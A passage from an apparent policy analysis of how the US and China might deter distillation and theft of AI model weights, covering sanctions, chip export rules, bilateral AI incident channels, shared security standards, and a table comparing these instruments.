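The American government has threatened several times in 2026 to penalise Chinese companies that distil American models. In April it promised to act against foreign companies that exploited American models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that in July, after the release of Kimi K3, officials treated small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, and covert distillation on an industrial scale, through fraudulent accounts or in breach of a company's terms, as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

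American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Sanctions can go further and freeze a company's American assets.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April, targets foreign adversaries that extract key technical features from closed American models. The bill would create a public list of attackers and make them eligible for the Entity List and for sanctions that block their property, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. A draft described in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* covered Russia as well as China, and encouraged a centre where companies could share evidence with the government's help. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an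 amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

The administration has used its existing powers cautiously. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the Commerce Department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. According to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, the department listed Apex because of a risk that it would divert restricted chips, so the listing was not a penalty for distillation. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted such chips.

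This record makes the threat less effective. If a company expects to gain $500 million from distillation and thinks it has a 20% chance of being sanctioned, the sanction must cost it more than $2.5 billion to deter it. If it puts the chance at 5% because it expects Washington to usually hold back for diplomatic reasons, the sanction must cost more than $10 billion. Being put on the Entity List may also hurt a Chinese developer less than it once did. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu, and has since released some of the strongest open-weight models.

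Courts are another obstacle. Global Times reports that a federal judge blocked some restrictions on Alibaba in October in a case about a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military. A designation for distillation would rest on account records that the government may not want to publish and disputed estimates of how much the copying helped.

Some evidence suggests that technical defences have had more effect than the threats. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story of 26 November carried by The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said that safeguards at American labs had slowed development at Z.ai and Moonshot. The sources may have reasons to exaggerate, but their account fits the view of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who told Axios that distillation was "definitely a technical issue".

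Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October, would have the American standards agency NIST work with companies on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would have to start talking to companies within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of finishing them, but would have no deadline for finishing. Companies with headquarters in China could not take part, but they and anyone else planning a distillation campaign could presumably read the standards, since NIST would put them on its website.

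These penalties protect the leaders' outputs but do not raise the weakest protection of model weights. They might even give rivals more reason to steal the weights, by making it harder to collect the models' answers.

### Restrictions on chips and on Chinese models

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule was meant to slow Chinese AI development, but it may also change how exposed Chinese models are to theft. If Alibaba and ByteDance can no longer rent chips in South-East Asia, they will have to do more of their training in China, away from foreign technicians and from governments friendly to Washington.

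The rule could also delay Chinese models. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing abroad. In the earlier example of two developers, the chance that someone would steal a model with the new capability in its first year was 20.5% when the follower was six months behind. If the follower were 12 months behind, only the leader would have such a model during that year, and the chance would fall to 5%. Delay is probably the largest effect American policy could have on the danger from weakly protected Chinese models. The effect is temporary, because the follower would still develop the capability, with no better security than before and perhaps less money to spend on it.

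Some critics want to restrict the use of Chinese models in America as well. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the government test these models, turn the results into standards for a trustworthy model, and use those standards to justify limits on American companies that host Chinese models. It estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing centre. It opposes an outright ban, partly because a ban would not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

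The proposed tests cover hidden back doors, political bias and how easily an attacker can manipulate a model, but not how well the developer guards its weights, so the proposal would need a separate standard for preventing theft.

NIST cannot make its guidelines binding, but SP 800-171, its publication on protecting sensitive government information, became a condition in defence contracts. The government could likewise require its AI suppliers to meet a standard for protecting model weights, and cloud customers might then ask for it too. This would give American developers a commercial reason to improve their security without a new law. But a company with no interest in government work could ignore the standard, as could nearly every developer in China.

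### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Only the Chinese government can readily make Chinese developers protect their models better, so American policy towards those developers depends partly on persuading it to do so. Talks between the two countries on AI have a short and mixed record. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese tended to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Alarm over Mythos in both capitals led them to discuss AI again in 2026.

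In September the United States and China set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions model weights or theft.

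The channel probably would not carry news of a theft. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to deal with AI agents that break into systems in the other country, accidental attacks that close a hospital, and deliberate attacks that use AI. When a file is stolen, none of these has happened yet. To report the theft, a country would also have to admit a weakness to its main rival, which might have stolen the file.

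The American and Chinese governments would both still gain from a warning if criminals had a stolen copy of a model. An American agency that knew a gang had taken a model good at attacking power grids could tell the Chinese government which weaknesses to repair, and expect the same in return. To make this possible, the two governments could define the theft of a dangerous model by a non-state group as an incident, whether or not anyone had used the model.

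A government would have to learn of a serious AI incident before it could warn another government. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would need a domestic system that required large AI companies to report such incidents, an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and technical staff to run the channel between them. The reports California requires would come too late for this. Triolo also thought the channel would last only if both sides could trust it with sensitive information.

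Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found that he had given no details of their content or of when the two countries would negotiate them. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Nothing published from the meeting commits either country to protect model weights. A fourth meeting was due in Miami in mid-December.

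Rivalry limited the talks. The new chip restrictions came three days before the presidents met, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

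### Should a country help its rival guard its models?

The United States and China could go further and exchange advice on preventing model theft. The exchange on testing methods that The Straits Times described is mainly about what a model will do for its users. Advice on theft would cover measures such as limiting copies of a model, watching for large data transfers and removing access when staff leave.

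One objection is that better security also helps a country protect its lead. Bessent argues that American labs must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, helping Moonshot or ByteDance keep their methods secret makes it harder for Americans to learn from them or to find out how close they are to catching up. American intelligence agencies would also lose some of the access they might want for gathering information, or for sabotage in a crisis.

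Judging by RAND's security levels, this objection seems to apply mainly to advice on reaching SL4 and above. A leading intelligence service should usually be able to get past measures up to SL3. If American advice helped a Chinese developer move from SL1 to SL3, criminals would find its models much harder to steal, while American agencies would have more work but would probably keep much of their access. Advice on SL4 and above would start to shut those agencies out. A government worried about losing access could therefore help its rival reach SL3 and withhold advice on the higher levels.

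The help would also reveal little that is secret, because RAND has already published its list of measures and companies in Beijing can read it. Chinese developers may lack a reason to spend the money, and American advice would not give them one. It could even make them less willing to spend it if they suspected that recommended software or chips contained a backdoor for American intelligence. General principles that each country carries out with its own equipment would be easier to trust.

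The objection is also weaker while China is behind the frontier, because the United States has little to gain from copying weaker models, and several Chinese companies publish their weights anyway. If a Chinese developer took the lead and kept its model closed, the United States would have more to lose by helping to protect it. An offer of help is therefore easiest to make while the United States is clearly ahead, and it would be hard to withdraw later.

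Agreeing on common measures is simpler than checking that they are followed. China would be unlikely to let American inspectors test the defences of ByteDance's training cluster, and American companies would refuse the same request from China. Each government could instead test its own developers and tell the other only which level of security they had reached. This would give both governments some assurance, but neither could tell if the other overstated its results. This may be good enough for protection against criminals, because a country that lies about its security leaves its own models exposed.

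### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it improves | How anyone checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models offered in Europe, including Chinese ones | Weight protection against criminals and insiders | Reports to the AI Office; information requests; fines | Paper checks; models kept out of Europe; publication ends the duty |
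| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Whether companies keep their own promises on weights | Published frameworks; whistleblowers; fines | Companies promise little; quiet thefts go unreported |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies, from January 2027 | The same, with faster reporting | Incident reports; fines | Much the same gaps |
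| Illinois's audit law | Companies within the state's reach | Whether practice matches policy | Audits | Auditors check procedures without testing defences |
| Government help | Nobody; companies choose to take part | Protection against states, mostly at leading developers | Tests as a condition of funding | The weakest firms get the least; vetting drives staff away |
| June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos, later eased | Anthropic and its foreign users | Access to two models, not their weights | Checks on customers | False accounts; allies lose useful tools |
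| 2025 rule on exporting weights, rescinded | Exporters of closed weights above 10^26 operations | The number and protection of copies abroad | Licences | No effect on copies at home |
| Penalties for distillation | Foreign companies that the government identifies | Protection of outputs, not weights | Account records and intelligence | Weak evidence; diplomatic restraint; a shift to theft |
| Limits on rented chips | Suppliers of advanced chips and computing to China | The time before a weakly protected rival catches up | Export enforcement | Evasion; the rival arrives later with no better security |
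| US–China incident channel | The two governments, by political agreement | Warning after an incident | Each side's own reporting | Neither admits a theft |
| Shared defensive standards, not yet agreed | Nobody, unless each government adopts them | The weakest protection in both countries | Each country's own testers | Distrust; false assurances; fear of protecting a rival's lead |
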